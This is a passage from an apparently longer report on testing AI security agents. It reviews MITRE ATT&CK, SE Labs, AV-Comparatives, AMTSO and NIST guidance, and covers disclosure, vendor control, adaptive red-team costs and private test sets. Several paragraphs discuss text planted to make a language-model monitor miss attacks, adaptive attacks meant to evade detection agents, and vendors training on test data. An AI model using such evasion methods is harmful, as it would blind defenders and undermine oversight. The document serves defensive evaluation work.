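Buyers can use the table to decide which claim they need, then ask the vendor for the evidence in that row. An agent that only sorts alerts for people who will read them all may need no more than the fourth row, while one that closes alerts unsupervised needs at least the sixth.

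### What MITRE's evaluations cover

The best-known independent test of security products is MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations. MITRE's staff copy the methods of a real group of attackers, step by step, and record what each product detects. In the latest published round for companies, 11 vendors faced imitations of Scattered Spider, a criminal group, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state-sponsored espionage group (MITRE, 2025). The evaluations test whole products, many of which have no AI agent that gives verdicts.

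Vendors know a lot about the attacks beforehand. MITRE (2024) announced on 30 January that the next round would cover ransomware and North Korean attacks on Macs. According to MITRE Engenuity's (2024) call for participation, testing began in the third quarter, at least five months later. IT-Administrator's *EDR und XDR* calls the evaluation an open-book test, because vendors can set up their products for the announced attacker. They can also change settings during the test, and MITRE marks any detection that follows such a change.

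This suits one of MITRE's aims, since Trifiletti writes in *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* that the programme is meant to help defenders, vendors and researchers learn together as well as to assess products. But an agent that detects an attack its vendor spent months preparing for may not detect the next one. Field Effect (2026), a vendor in this year's evaluation, says it doesn't adjust for particular scenarios, though a buyer can't confirm that from a score.

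Of the eight steps, MITRE covers step 3 fairly well. It has measured false alarms since 2024, and its 2025 round included a test made up entirely of harmless activity. Products from Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos blocked some of that activity, according to Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*. MITRE also marks changes in settings, which covers part of step 2. Its attacks used legitimate programs already on the machines, which covers a little of step 4.

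The 2025 round also shows how difficult mimicry is to test. MITRE had planned to test whether products could stop an intruder who changes which login systems a company trusts. Forrester reports that MITRE dropped the test because legitimate administration and malicious activity were too hard to tell apart. Administrators also make such changes, so an attacker who wanted to blend in would have good reason to choose them.

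MITRE's test doesn't cover step 5, since it uses the same attack plan for every product and doesn't revise the plan when a product detects something. Revising the plan would make the products harder to compare, and comparing them is a large part of why vendors and buyers want the test.

MITRE also doesn't calculate an overall score, so others do. Techzine (2025) puts the average for the 2025 round at almost 100% and suggests that the test has become too easy. IT-Administrator counted only detections that explained the attacker's aim or technique and needed no change of settings. By that count, the median product detected 33 of 90 steps, the worst detected 10, and three products detected 89 or 90 without a false alarm. The two sources can't be measuring the same thing, and they probably differ in what they count as a detection.

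IT-Administrator's count also supports reporting each route separately, since a single total would have hidden the difference between them. One product detected 23 of the 28 steps in the malware scenario but none in the scenario built around stolen identities and cloud services.

### Other testers and official guidance

Poireault (2026), in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*, reports that the large vendors Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos have joined PIVOT, a new programme from the British testing company SE Labs. SE Labs' hackers have been imitating known hacking groups since July 2026, and the company expects to publish results in January 2027. The hackers follow each attack to its end, so the results should distinguish a product that stopped an intruder early from one that raised an alert while the intruder carried on. The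 test is close to step 3 with a deadline for detection. Vendors can prepare for it by studying published reports on the groups being imitated.

AV-Comparatives' *Toughest Test Yet* (2026) describes a test of 14 products against 50 attacks that run from a phishing email to data theft. The testers used AI to help build their attack tools, which makes it harder for vendors to prepare by collecting samples. Eleven products met the 92% threshold for certification. But every product faced the same set of attacks, so this too is a test against capable attackers who don't adapt to each product.

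The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include vendors and testers, sets rules for how to run such tests. Under its principles, testers should be unbiased and open about their methods, check that samples really are malicious or harmless, and draw only conclusions that their results support. Its testing standard also requires testers to tell vendors about a test in advance and let them comment. These rules support steps 1 to 3 and would improve any later step, but they don't require an attacker who adapts.

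The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) comes closer to step 5. Its *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) classifies attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, which helps in writing the claim in step 1. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from NIST's AI safety institute, advises testers to develop new attacks for new models, report results for each type of task, and repeat attempts. The advice is about agents that attackers take over, but all three points also apply to agents that detect attacks. Neither document sets a pass mark or certifies products.

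### Should testers publish the attacks that worked?

Other researchers can't properly check an evasion test without access to the attacks. They need to confirm that each altered attack still does harm and to test newer models on the same attacks. Openness also helps catch mistakes. Abbasi and colleagues found that an earlier version of their own study had attached the wrong tool output to some of the steps it analysed. They have since published their code, their results and every answer from the monitor.

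The argument against publication is that attackers copy what they read, as they did with the FRUITSHELL comment. A sentence aimed at a language model is also much easier to reuse than an ordinary software exploit. Once a sample is public, it may enter the training data of future models, which would make it unreliable for later tests.

Testers can describe the kinds of attack they used, report how often each succeeded, and publish the scoring software, while giving working samples only to the affected vendors and to researchers who agree to keep them private. The only attack Abbasi and colleagues published was a simple way of lengthening planted text. Withholding an attack's exact wording seems right while products are still vulnerable to it, but withholding the success rates would mostly protect vendors.

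### Vendors' control over testing

Vendors can also restrict testing. Licences for security software sometimes forbid customers to publish results, and an agent that runs on the vendor's servers can't be tested without an account. In 2017, a US court refused to stop the testing company NSS Labs from publishing results for CrowdStrike's product. CrowdStrike had argued that NSS broke its licence terms and tested the product badly.

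If a vendor can approve the tester, the method and the publication of results, buyers will mostly see tests that went well. Vendors do have some good arguments for this control. A tester who sets up a product incorrectly can damage its reputation with a meaningless score, and thousands of attacks on a shared service could affect other customers.

Voluntary tests have a milder form of the same problem. The number of vendors in MITRE's evaluation fell from 30 in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, according to Poireault. SentinelOne (2025) and Palo Alto Networks both said they withdrew because they had other priorities for their engineers, which may well be true. But MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, also conceded that his team might have made the 2025 test too hard. Adding an adaptive attacker would make a test much harder, so testers who depend on volunteers have a reason not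 to add one.

AV-Comparatives reduces the risk for vendors by not naming the three products that fell short of certification. That probably encourages more vendors to take part, but a buyer reading the list of certified products can't tell whether a missing product failed or never entered.

Buyers can insist on the right to test before they sign. IT-Administrator suggests asking for any independent test from the past three years, since demanding MITRE's would rule out much of the market. For an agent that closes alerts on its own, a buyer should also ask for permission to hire a team to attack it and to share the results with other customers.

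### The cost of an adaptive test

In the example, the team could make up to 7,200 attempts on the 90 detected attacks. At 31 cents each, the cost per question for Claude Opus 4.8 in *Beyond Success Rate*, running the model would cost about $2,200. Two specialists at an assumed $1,500 a day each would cost $60,000 for four weeks. Most of the expense is in people, but automated attacks can be expensive too. *The Attacker Moves Second* describes a standard method that makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to produce a short piece of text.

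A mid-sized company probably can't afford this for every product it considers. Several customers buying the same agent could share the cost of step 5, and each could then run steps 3, 4 and 6 on its own data. The shared result would be less exact for each customer, because customers' instructions and records differ.

Adaptive results are also hard to compare. *The Attacker Moves Second* warns readers not to rank the twelve defences by its figures, because the tasks and attacks differed between defences. If one team breaks agent A and another fails to break agent B, B may be stronger or the second team may be less skilled. The fairest comparison has the same team attack both agents with the same budget. The team will still learn from the first agent before attacking the second, so half of the attacks should start with A and half with B.

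A fixed test set doesn't have these problems, which is a good reason to keep one alongside the adaptive test.

### Private test sets

Keeping the test attacks secret stops vendors from preparing for them and keeps them out of training data. But outsiders would see only the scores, so they couldn't check whether the set contains mislabelled cases or attacks that no longer work, or whether it favours one vendor.

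SE Labs deals with part of this by showing its evidence to analysts at the technology advisory firms Gartner and Forrester before it publishes. Testers can also publish a hash of the test set beforehand and release the attacks after retiring them. Researchers could then check old results, though too late to help anyone who had already bought a product based on them.

A private test set doesn't stay private for long if the agent runs on the vendor's servers, because the vendor can save every attack that passes through them. The tester should get a written promise that the vendor won't keep the test data or train on it, and should still replace part of the set for each round. If an agent does much better on the old attacks than on the new ones, and the new ones aren't harder, its vendor has probably seen the old ones.
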